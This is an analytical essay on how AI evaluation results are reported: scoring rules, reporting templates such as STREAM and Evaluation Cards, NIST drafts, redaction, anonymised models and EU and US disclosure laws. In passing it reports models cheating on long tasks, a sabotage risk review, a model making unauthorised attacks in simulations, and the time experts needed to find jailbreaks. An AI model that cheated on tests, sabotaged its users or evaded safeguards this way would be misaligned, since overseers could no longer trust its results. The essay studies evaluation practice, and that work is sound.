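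Coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the public can learn about a scoring rule if the evaluator makes it part of the finding. METR put all three estimates in its summary and endorsed none of them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the disagreement in its headline, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* in effect did the same. Neither outlet reduced the result to 11.3 hours, though two headlines from the technology press don't show what most readers remember.

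The best compromise is for evaluators to choose the main scoring rule before they see the results, and to lead with the resulting score and its interval. If another reasonable rule would change the conclusion, its result belongs in the same sentence, as in "about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 if it counts as success". Smaller differences can go in a table. Choosing the rule in advance stops evaluators from picking the most dramatic number, and reporting the alternative shows readers how much the choice matters.

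A report also needs several scores when a model's abilities are uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Averaging that result with the coding scores would hide a weakness that matters to anyone planning to let AI do research unsupervised.

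## Reporting templates and reproducibility

A reader who doubts a published score can recalculate it from the model's original outputs, run the test again, or compare the score with results from elsewhere. Each check requires the evaluator to publish different things.

| Check | What the evaluator needs to publish | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analysing the same outputs | The transcripts, or at least the result of every attempt at every question, with the grading rules and the calculation behind the score | Grading mistakes, and conclusions that depend on one scoring rule |
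| Rerunning the same test | The questions, harness, exact model version, settings, budget and grading instructions | Mistakes in the original run, and lucky results |
| Comparing results from different sources | Unambiguous names for the model, test, subset and metric, with any differences in set-up | Scores that are out of line with other people's |

Re-analysis is the easiest check because it doesn't require access to the model. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR treated cheating. With the outcome of every attempt and a note of which ones involved cheating, anyone could calculate a fourth using a different rule. Full transcripts are even more useful, since readers might have found the failed tool calls in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 from them, but not from a list of right and wrong answers.

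*Reproducibility* usually means that another party can repeat an evaluation from its report and materials and get a consistent result. Rerunning the test is the strictest check, but it requires access to the version of the model that the evaluator tested, even with perfect instructions.

Comparing results requires less detail than reproducing them, but evaluators have to use the same names for the same things. If one evaluator reports "GPT-4o" and another reports a dated version of it, somebody has to work out whether they tested the same model.

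### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the checklist after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some of the eight authors work at METR and SecureBio, which also test models.

| Category | Number of criteria | Example of what a report should state |
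|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How well the human graders agreed with one another |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which versions of the model the evaluator tested, and how they differ from the released one |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
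| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test for comparison, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum and a higher standard for full credit. When a language model grades the answers, for example, the minimum includes stating whether anyone checked its grades against those of human experts or another automatic grader. For full credit, the report must also give a measure of their agreement and state whether the check covered the whole test. McCaslin and colleagues invented an example for every criterion. In the example for this criterion, three microbiologists regraded a random tenth of 1,920 answers, and their grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with the model's.

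The criterion on dangerous abilities is more demanding because the evaluator has to decide what a score would mean. In the invented example, science undergraduates score 60%, and the multiple-choice test is probably easier than real laboratory work. A score below 60% is therefore strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, so more testing is needed. The evaluator must also report whether they chose the threshold before running the test.

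A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum, and no points otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think a report contains enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

They also count only what is in the report. If a test's designers published experts' scores in their own paper but the developer's report omits them, the developer gets no credit. This rule spares readers from searching other papers to interpret one card, though it can seem harsh because the information is public.

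A good STREAM score reflects good reporting, not necessarily a good test. The same is true of Audit Cards, the template by Staufer and colleagues. STREAM covers only some of the roles behind a test result. Under STREAM, a report should state who wrote the answer key, the graders' qualifications and affiliations, and the developer's part in any test it created jointly with someone else. But none of the 28 criteria covers who ran the test, who approved the text or who paid. Audit Cards covers more of these roles.

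### How three reports scored

Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, used it to score the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, probably because some are alternatives. For example, the criteria for human graders don't apply to a test that is graded automatically.

Across the three reports, developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria for at least one test, and fully met eight. These totals combine the best entries from three companies, and no single test came close to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a good deal by adopting one another's reporting practices.

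No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. One of these is to print an example question. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without an example, readers can't tell whether the answers were simple facts or workable plans. Developers may worry that an example would reveal something dangerous or end up in a model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and point out that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

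Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open and left out others whose reports contained too little to score, so the scores are somewhat generous to the industry. But they are also harsh, because the reports were judged by a standard that had not been published when the companies wrote them. The scoring also involved judgement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one analyst made the initial assessment before the group discussed it.

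Three reports from one spring can't represent the industry in late 2026, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already becoming more detailed. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic later published one for the expert panel on Claude Mythos Preview, stating how many top ratings it would have treated as a meaningful warning. But in another later document, SecureBio did not name the model that graded GPT-5.5's protein design plan, although STREAM's minimum for automatic grading includes naming it.

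### Evaluation Cards

STREAM helps people write or read one report at a time. The EvalEval Coalition built Evaluation Cards, described in a June 2026 paper, to make results from different sources easier to compare. To decide what a record should contain, its researchers screened 748 papers and extracted 730 recommendations from the 52 they kept. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their paper has small inconsistencies of the kind that a structured record should prevent. It gives the number of interviews as 10 in some places and 12 in others, and has two slightly different totals for the results in the collection.

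The system joins three kinds of record:

- **Benchmark records** describe what a test measures and how it works. A language model drafts them from papers and online repositories.
- **Run records** contain the scores, and may include the settings and the name of whoever reported them.
- **Model records** contain details such as the release date and size.

Each score gets a full path that names the benchmark, subset and metric. For example, "GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH" becomes "The company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5 scored 99.4% accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500." A different subset or metric gets a different path, so readers are less likely to compare two scores that only appear to measure the same thing.

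The software labels each record by whether the minimum settings for a rerun are present, how many of 28 descriptive fields are filled in, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether different reports of the same result disagree. Researchers can see which settings are missing. Other readers get a plain sentence instead, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

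### How complete the public record is

In June 2026, the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The EvalEval Coalition grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one of the settings it considers the minimum needed for a rerun.

That minimum is very low. For an ordinary test, it is the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of the output. For agents, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no agent result included the plan or the limits. The roughly 3.5% of combinations that had the minimum settings were not necessarily fully documented, because an ordinary result can meet the minimum without any information about the prompt, the safeguards or the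 number of attempts.

In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

However, these figures cover only what is in the collection, and evaluators may have published more. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and from software that converts other evaluation formats. If a developer stated the temperature in a system card but nobody copied it into the collection, the field is empty. This may partly explain how developers compare with outside evaluators, because an evaluator who uses standard software can export the settings automatically.

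The finding on benchmark descriptions needs even more caution. The median benchmark had entries for only three of the 28 descriptive fields (10.7%), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a matching record had entries for 93% of the fields on average, and the rest for 11%. The median therefore seems to be low mainly because most benchmarks had no record in the system yet. Their designers may have documented them well elsewhere.

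The collection also contains few independent checks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the coalition's 5% threshold. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

Some of these differences may not be real disagreements. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 30-question test, two extra correct answers exceed it. The software can also match the wrong records. In samples the researchers checked by hand, it identified models correctly 98.3% of the time, metrics 86.7% and benchmarks only 77.4%. One of the coalition's examples is "Llama 3.2", with scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the same benchmark. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested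 different models.

### One result as a record

The coalition's paper includes a result for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The result comes from HELM, a testing project at Stanford University.

| Field | Entry | Gap or remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, version of 20 November 2024 | None, since the date identifies the version |
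| Where the model ran | "Unknown" | Readers can't tell which service or computers supplied the answers |
| Test | MMLU-Pro, within the HELM Capabilities suite | The entry doesn't include the number of questions used |
| Metric | "COT correct", meaning correct answers after step-by-step reasoning | This may not match another source's "accuracy" |
| Score | 0.713 | The entry has no margin of error |
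| Harness | HELM, version "unknown" | A later version might give a different score |
| Reported by | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | The entry doesn't identify a team or a person |
| Relationship to the developer | Third party | Reporters supply this label themselves |

This record is good enough for a careful comparison. A reader can find other MMLU-Pro scores for the same version of GPT-4o and check whether they use the same metric. It is much less useful for a rerun, because a different score could be due to the harness version or to where the model ran. The record also gives only a single average, so nobody can re-analyse the result unless the evaluator adds the result for each question, which the format for run records allows.

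A field can also be misleading when it is filled in. In the paper's other example, the company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, on a set of science questions called GPQA Diamond, and the model scored 84.3%. The benchmark record attached to this result describes GPQA as a set of 448 questions, but Diamond is a subset of 198, and the unrounded score is exactly 167 out of 198. Someone who relied on the record would calculate a 95% interval of about 81–87%, when the correct one is about 79–89%.

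The label for the evaluator's relationship to the developer is useful but crude, with only three values: first party, third party and collaborative. The RNA design test that Anthropic ran and Dyno Therapeutics graded would presumably count as collaborative, but readers would still need to know which company graded it.

### Two drafts from NIST

NIST published two relevant drafts in 2026. NIST AI 800-2 covers carrying out tests, and NIST AI 300-1 covers documenting models and datasets. Both are voluntary.

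| | NIST AI 800-2 | NIST AI 300-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Public documentation of AI models and datasets |
| Main users | Technical staff who run evaluations | Organisations that provide or use AI products |
| Form | Recommended practices and a glossary | Guidance, with templates that contain requirements |
| First public draft | January 2026 | July 2026 |
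| Deadline for comments | 31 March 2026 | 16 September 2026 |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote AI 800-2 from its experience of testing advanced models with American AI companies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, lists the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Unlike STREAM, AI 800-2 includes advice on how to test well, but it covers only automated benchmarks, whereas STREAM also has criteria for human graders. The Center expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

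AI 300-1 is closer to a formal template. An organisation can claim that a document conforms to it only if the document meets the template's requirements. Different fields can extend the basic template with *profiles*, which are sets of additional requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend publishing documentation in both machine-readable and human-readable forms. This would address one of the main weaknesses of Evaluation Cards, because the coalition's software could collect the settings without anyone having to search a long PDF.

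The text may change a good deal before it becomes a standard. NIST plans to send a final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. That committee would have to propose it as a project to the international committee, which would have to accept it. NIST would then be only one of many participants.

### How strict a template should be

Without a template, readers notice an omission only if they know what should be there. Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro looked complete until Reed and colleagues added the human scores. In a standard table, an empty row labelled "human comparison" would have shown any reader that the scores were missing. Fixed fields also make reports easier to compare, because each item is in the same place.

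Templates may also save time. Developers often write their reports under commercial pressure, and McCaslin and colleagues expect a clear list to spare them from working out what to include. Companies have told NIST much the same about standard documentation. This is plausible, but it is a prediction by people who support templates, not a measurement. McCaslin and colleagues also point to reporting standards in medicine and machine learning. Those standards show that a field can adopt a checklist, but not that the checklist made its results more reliable.

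One objection to reporting templates is that people fill them in without telling readers much. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, a report must state the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key, because "describe how the test was developed" would invite padding. But an evaluator who never checked an automatic grader can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. That makes sense in a measure of openness, though it means a report with a carefully checked grader can earn the same mark as one with an unchecked grader.

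People may then treat the mark as a safety rating. The EvalEval Coalition calls this danger *safetywashing* and has decided not to award grades or set a pass mark. But it does calculate a completeness score, and a company could easily advertise a high one. A template also can't detect false entries. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a reason for more openness, but a company willing to rig a test would also be willing to enter false information in the template.

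Another objection is that unusual evaluations don't fit a standard template. STREAM doesn't fully cover red teaming or *uplift studies*, in which people attempt a task with and without help from an AI system. Readers of an uplift study need to know how closely the participants resemble the people who might misuse the model, whether the participants had days or months to learn, and whether a harmless microbe stood in for a dangerous one. A form for benchmarks has no obvious place for much of this. The psychiatrist's sessions with Mythos Preview, which had no answer key, would fit even worse. If such a report left half the fields blank, it would look evasive even though the questions didn't apply.

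Reporting templates burden small evaluators most. For a test with human comparisons and one kind of grader, STREAM has up to 18 criteria, plus five that apply once to the whole report. An evaluator with six such tests would have up to 113 criteria to meet. McCaslin and colleagues found that many need only a few sentences, and some answers can cover several tests. Even so, the work could take days, which is a much greater burden for a team of three than for a large developer. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend matching the amount of documentation to an organisation's size and resources.

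The EvalEval Coalition concludes from this that a standard should be permissive. Evaluators would fill in what they can, software would collect what it can find, and an incomplete record would still be useful. The coalition argues that manual forms duplicate work and have not caught on. A permissive standard is a good way to organise existing results. But software can't recover a setting that nobody wrote down, and if every field is optional, a developer can omit the same awkward ones each time.

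A short required core with optional modules would address most of these objections. The core would contain what almost any reader needs: the model version, the set-up, the number of attempts, how the evaluator reached the result, how uncertain that result is, and who designed, ran, graded and interpreted the test. Benchmarks, uplift studies and expert interviews could each have a separate module, perhaps as profiles of the kind NIST proposes. A team of three would have to complete only the core and one module.

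Each field should also accept "not done", "not applicable" and "withheld", the last for things like secret test questions. A blank would then mean only that nobody had answered. A psychiatrist could mark the answer key "not applicable", and a developer that had skipped a check would have to either admit it or leave the field visibly blank.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts of the template they know most about, such as how they built the test, which would also save the developer time. If the form recorded who had completed each part, readers could see which statements came from the outside evaluator and which from the developer.

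## What reports may withhold, and from whom

An evaluator who marks a field "withheld" should also give the reason. Publishing a detail might help someone cause harm, publishing the test questions might spoil the test, or the information might be commercially sensitive. Each reason justifies withholding different information from different readers.

| Reason | What an evaluator may leave out | Who shouldn't see it | When the reason may end |
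|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Questions and answers about weapons; working attacks on safeguards | The public | When the developer fixes the flaw, though knowledge about weapons may stay dangerous |
| Spoiling the test | Questions and answer keys | The public and AI developers | When the evaluator retires the test |
| Commercial sensitivity | How a model or its safeguards work; plans for unreleased products | Competitors, and therefore the public | When the product comes out or goes out of date |

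If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs the details to fix the flaw, but the public shouldn't have them. Sharing test questions with the developer is riskier than sharing them with other readers, because the developer could train its next model on them. An evaluator may therefore have good reason to keep even harmless material, such as a set of mathematics problems, from every AI company.

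None of the three reasons normally justifies withholding the score. Nobody can learn from a score of 65% how to grow a virus, what a test question was or how the model works. But news that a particular model is unusually helpful with weapons might attract people who want that help, so an evaluator might delay publishing the score until the developer has added safeguards.

None of these reasons alone justifies hiding that a test took place. Developers routinely publish that they test for biological risks, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing about one more test. But readers who don't know about a test can't notice that its result is missing. Commercial secrecy is the strongest reason for silence, because announcing a test of an unreleased model reveals that the model exists. Even then, the evaluator could wait until the launch to announce the test, or refer to the model only as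 "an unreleased model".

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, gave versions of all three reasons in its first policy, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It aimed to publish only some results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". The list is reasonable, but a reader who finds a result missing can't tell which item applied. UK AISI disclosed in a later account of its first year that it had evaluated 16 models and couldn't release all the results. The total at least helps readers see how much testing remained private.

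### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's 2026 guidance, the ISED post that also recommends confidence intervals, covers both what evaluators should publish and what they may keep back. It belongs to a series by an international network of government institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as "a case for maximum transparency", and the Canadian institute does want openness to be the default. It proposes that every evaluator disclose at least five things:

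- **Intent:** The question the test should answer, and the kind of use it represents, such as a single request from an ordinary user or hundreds of attempts at misuse.
- **Method:** What the evaluator measured, how, and why that measure suits the purpose. This includes the version and prompt of any LLM judge, the rubric for human graders, and how far people checked automatic grades. It also includes the dataset's subjects, languages and date, because a question such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Canada?" doesn't always have the same answer.
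- **Model specifications:** The version and any settings that could change the result, such as the temperature and system prompt.
- **Caveats and limitations:** The statistical uncertainty, any known errors in the measurement, and whether models now score so high that the test no longer separates them.
- **Potential conflicts of interest:** The evaluator's relationship with the company that developed or deployed the model.

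The Institute wants evaluators, whether companies, government agencies or academics, to disclose their ties to the developer so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need further independent testing. But the guidance doesn't list which ties count, so an evaluator that took no fee might report no conflict even if it needed the developer's approval to publish.

The Institute also wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, but the riskiest systems are also the ones whose test materials are most dangerous to publish. As the risk rises, it is probably best to publish more about the evaluator and the method while withholding more of the test materials.

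The guidance names three kinds of material that evaluators may withhold: datasets with safety-critical contents, insights from adversarial testing that could help attackers, and test sets that could end up in training data. Commercial secrets are not on this list, which is sensible because evaluators have no reason of their own to protect them. A developer that wants something removed for commercial reasons should have to ask, and the evaluator can then report the request.

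How much an evaluator shares should depend on the audience:

- **The public** gets enough to understand the result, with as little as possible that would help someone misuse the model.
- **Trusted bodies**, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive material under suitable controls.
- **The developer or system owner** may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make the system safer.

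Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with particular outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. But the Canadian guidance doesn't settle who decides which bodies deserve trust. If developers choose for themselves, they could favour the bodies least likely to object.

AI companies had discussed a similar scheme for biological tests in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into what should be public, what should stay within trusted expert networks, and what should remain private. The two schemes differ mainly in how they handle uncertain cases. The Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so is safe, whereas the Canadian approach requires evaluators to have a reason for withholding it. The Forum's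 caution makes sense for a laboratory protocol, which nobody can take back after publication, but much less for the number of questions or the graders' qualifications. Its members, as developers, also have an interest in keeping awkward results private.

### One evaluation in three versions

Suppose a small non-profit tests a new model, Larch, on 120 private questions about why laboratory experiments failed. With safeguards off, Larch answers 78 correctly, or 65%, while a panel of biologists averages 48%. With safeguards on, it refuses 114 of the questions. The evaluator's red team then spends five hours on a separate set of dangerous requests and finds an attack that gets past the safeguards. The evaluator could divide its findings like this:

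| Part of the report | Public version | Version for a trusted body | Version for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Larch's exact version, its tools, the number of attempts, and the safeguards in each run | The same, plus the developer's confidential description of its filters | The same as the public version |
| Questions | Their number and broad subject, who wrote them, how others checked the answers, and a harmless sample | All 120 questions and answers | The same as the public version |
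| Scores | 65% (95% interval: 56–73%), the biologists' 48%, and the 114 refusals | The same, plus every response and grade | The same, plus scores by broad subject |
| Attack on the safeguards | That it worked, how long it took to find, and whether the developer has fixed the flaw | The full method and transcripts | The full method and transcripts |
| Ties to the developer | Free access, no fee, and a right to request redactions | The same, plus the contract | The same as the public version |
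| Omissions | What is missing, why, and who has seen it | Nothing withheld | The questions, with the reason |

The developer gets the attack but not the test questions. The questions stay secret only if the developer doesn't log them when the evaluator sends them to Larch. The red team needed a separate set of requests because, if it had attacked the safeguards with the 120 test questions, the transcripts given to the developer would have revealed those questions.

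The score is the same in all three versions, and the conclusion should be too. Suppose 30 of the questions cover the subject that most worries the evaluator, and Larch gets 27 of them right (90%), compared with 51 of the other 90 (57%). The public version may need to omit the subject's name. But if it gives only the overall 65%, readers will think the model is less dangerous than the evaluator does. It should therefore also say that Larch did much better in the area of greatest concern. A trusted body that has read everything can check that the public wording is fair.

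### Substitutes for full disclosure

For hazardous datasets, ISED recommends that evaluators publish how they built and validated the data, with some metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, from May 2024, shows how much a report can disclose without releasing the questions. UK AISI tested five models on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, and described four subject areas and the sources of knowledge that each required. It also disclosed that the human experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.

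UK AISI had also checked its automatic grader against people. On answers set aside for this check, the grader marked as correct fewer than 1% of those that people had judged incorrect. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the human graders' agreement with one another was 0.8.

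An outsider can use such a description to find weaknesses without seeing the questions. UK AISI concluded that most of the models performed similarly to human experts, but according to a footnote, only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and only three answered those in two of the other areas. The result might have been different with other experts. However, an outsider can't check whether the questions fit the description.

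A *harmless sample item* helps readers judge a test they can't see, since a biologist can tell what kind of knowledge the item calls for. If the evaluator writes the item for the report, it reveals none of the real test. But the evaluator may pick an unusually impressive example, and readers can't tell whether the other questions are as good.

*Held-out test sets*, which the evaluator never publishes, let outsiders check for contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it may have seen the public ones in training. In the same 2024 tests, UK AISI used 95 public hacking challenges and 10 private ones. The models did about equally well on both, so leaked solutions probably didn't explain their scores. But with only ten private challenges, each one is worth ten percentage points of the private score. ISED suggests evaluators need to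 keep back a large proportion of their questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The exact proportion is still under debate.

A neutral organisation can also hold the data and run the tests. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which some participants submit private datasets and others submit models. NIST runs the models itself and publishes each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty. Outsiders can then compare models on data that the developers couldn't have trained on, and new developers can submit models for the same test, which stays unpublished. Outsiders still have to trust NIST and the data's owner that the questions are good. The programme began small, with three tests and results from one model.

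Marked redactions show readers where an argument depends on evidence they can't see. Anthropic used them in its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which its models deliberately undermine the people relying on them. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic made clear which of its beliefs rested on redacted evidence. Readers can then ask how much of the conclusion would hold without that evidence. If Anthropic had deleted the passages without marking them, the argument might have looked complete.

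A redaction mark doesn't show whether the hidden text supports the claim, so the public needs *confirmation by a trusted body* that has read it. METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions "justified on balance". The LessWrong post welcomes this as an answer to the worry that developers might lie about their safety testing. The answer is only partial, because METR could catch contradictions and weak reasoning but, like any current evaluator, couldn't rule out deception.

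Readers also need to check exactly what the trusted body confirmed. For example, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but its review didn't cover Anthropic's decision to withhold evidence.

Confirmation can also go out of date. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and said it would update its review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Without a commitment like this, a developer could revise its report and still benefit from a review of the old version.

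### When the evaluator is named and the model is not

UK AISI put its own name on the results of its May 2024 tests but called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models came from "major labs" and were already in public use. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers didn't know which models these were, or whether the Institute had tested the latest versions. UK AISI also declined to name the companies publicly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It did give each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

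The colours were more useful than no labels because each model kept the same one throughout. Green complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful requests without any attempt to get around its safeguards. It also completed less than 10% of a set of short computing tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. Readers could therefore see that the model most willing to help with harmful requests was not the most capable, but people using Green had no way to find out that these results were about their model.

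UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. UK AISI wrote that it did "not label specific models or companies" because it wanted to show trends, not compare products. Leaving out names may also make companies that give the Institute access voluntarily more willing to let it publish bad results, but this is only a guess, since UK AISI didn't give that reason.

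Anonymity can also keep attackers from learning which system is easiest to break. UK AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests on Model A, but more than seven hours on Model B. Naming Model A might have directed attackers to it. However, the attack used a publicly known flaw, so capable attackers could probably have found it without knowing the name. Customers choosing between the two systems had more to lose than attackers did from not knowing which was which.

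The missing names make the finding harder to interpret. If one company built both models, it had greatly improved its safeguards in six months, but if different companies built them, the gap may only show that one took more care than the other. UK AISI found both kinds of difference elsewhere in its testing, and it warned that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems measured. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that protection "still varies across companies", but readers couldn't find out which companies had weaker protection.

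Outsiders also can't rerun a test of an unnamed model, compare the result with the developer's system card, or correct for known problems. UK AISI placed each result on its charts by the model's original release date, although it had tested later versions of some older models. It warned that the charts might therefore understate the pace of improvement. Readers who knew the models' names and versions could have moved those results to the right dates. Few companies make leading models, so specialists may be able to guess some of the names from the release dates. Anonymity may mostly affect readers who know less about the industry.

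UK AISI sometimes names the models it evaluates. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation that named OpenAI's o1. They warned that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and that naming a product didn't mean they endorsed it. By 2026, UK AISI was regularly naming models in reports on individual systems. Its *Updates on AISI's work* includes evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. In the Astra evaluation, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A government evaluator can therefore publish unfavourable results about a named model, although the public doesn't know what other results UK AISI has kept private.

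Leaving out model names is easiest to defend in a report on broad trends. Even there, each model should keep one label throughout, and readers should be able to tell which models share a developer. If the evaluator withholds a name to protect a vulnerable system, it should say when it will reveal the name, such as when the developer fixes the flaw. It should also set a deadline in case the developer never fixes it, because that is when the system's users would most need to know.

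## What laws and codes require

Unless a law requires otherwise, a government institute can leave a model's name out of its report, and a developer can leave its evaluators out of a system card. In 2025 and 2026, the European Union and three American states introduced rules on what developers of the most advanced models must report. None requires a developer to publish the name of an organisation that tested its model.

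The state laws apply to *frontier models*, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The laws place their main duties on *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning the potential for large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities.

| Instrument | Must a developer use an outside evaluator? | Must a report name it? | What must the report contain? | Who receives it? |
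|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Yes, with two exceptions | Not expressly, but the developer must explain its choice | Methods, results, sample outputs and any available outside reports | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | The public |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | The same as in California | The public |
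| Illinois SB 315 | For an annual compliance audit, but not for testing models | Audit staff, yes; testers, no | The same as in New York, plus an audit report | The public; two state authorities also get the redacted audit |
| California SB 813 | No | Not applicable, since the evaluator reports on itself | The evaluator's methods, and changes to its funding and governance | A state agency and the legislature |
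| California AB 1405 | No | The auditor must sign its report and join a public registry | Scope, results, limitations and a signed statement | The audited company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that signs it and then doesn't use or name an outside evaluator breaks no law.

Most of the legal duties had not started by December 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. New York's law follows on 1 January 2027, Illinois doesn't require audits until 2028, and California's registry of auditors opens by 2029. Only the EU code and SB 53 could therefore have led to required reports by the end of 2026. The EU's reports go to the regulator in confidence, so outsiders can't easily count them. The law firm ZwillGen says a system card can serve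 as the report California requires, so some 2026 cards may already be legal filings.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to comply. Companies choose whether to sign it, and following it isn't conclusive proof that they have obeyed the Act.

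A company that signs must give the AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission, a *Model Report* by the time it puts a model on the market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and gets an interim report. The full report must include:

- **Results:** The results of every evaluation that helps readers understand the systemic risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and any comparison with human scores.
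- **Samples:** At least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- **Access:** What access and resources the company's own evaluators and outside evaluators had.
- **Outside reports:** Any available reports by outside evaluators.
- **Choice of evaluator:** Why the company chose its outside evaluator, or why it didn't need one.

Random samples are better than excerpts the developer picked, but five are very few. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts, five random samples would have a 59% chance of including no cheating. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs to.

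The Code requires outside evaluations in addition to the company's own, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create materially different ways for the risk to arise, must score at most negligibly higher on suitable benchmarks, and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This exception avoids repeating expensive tests for a minor update, but the company makes the comparison itself.

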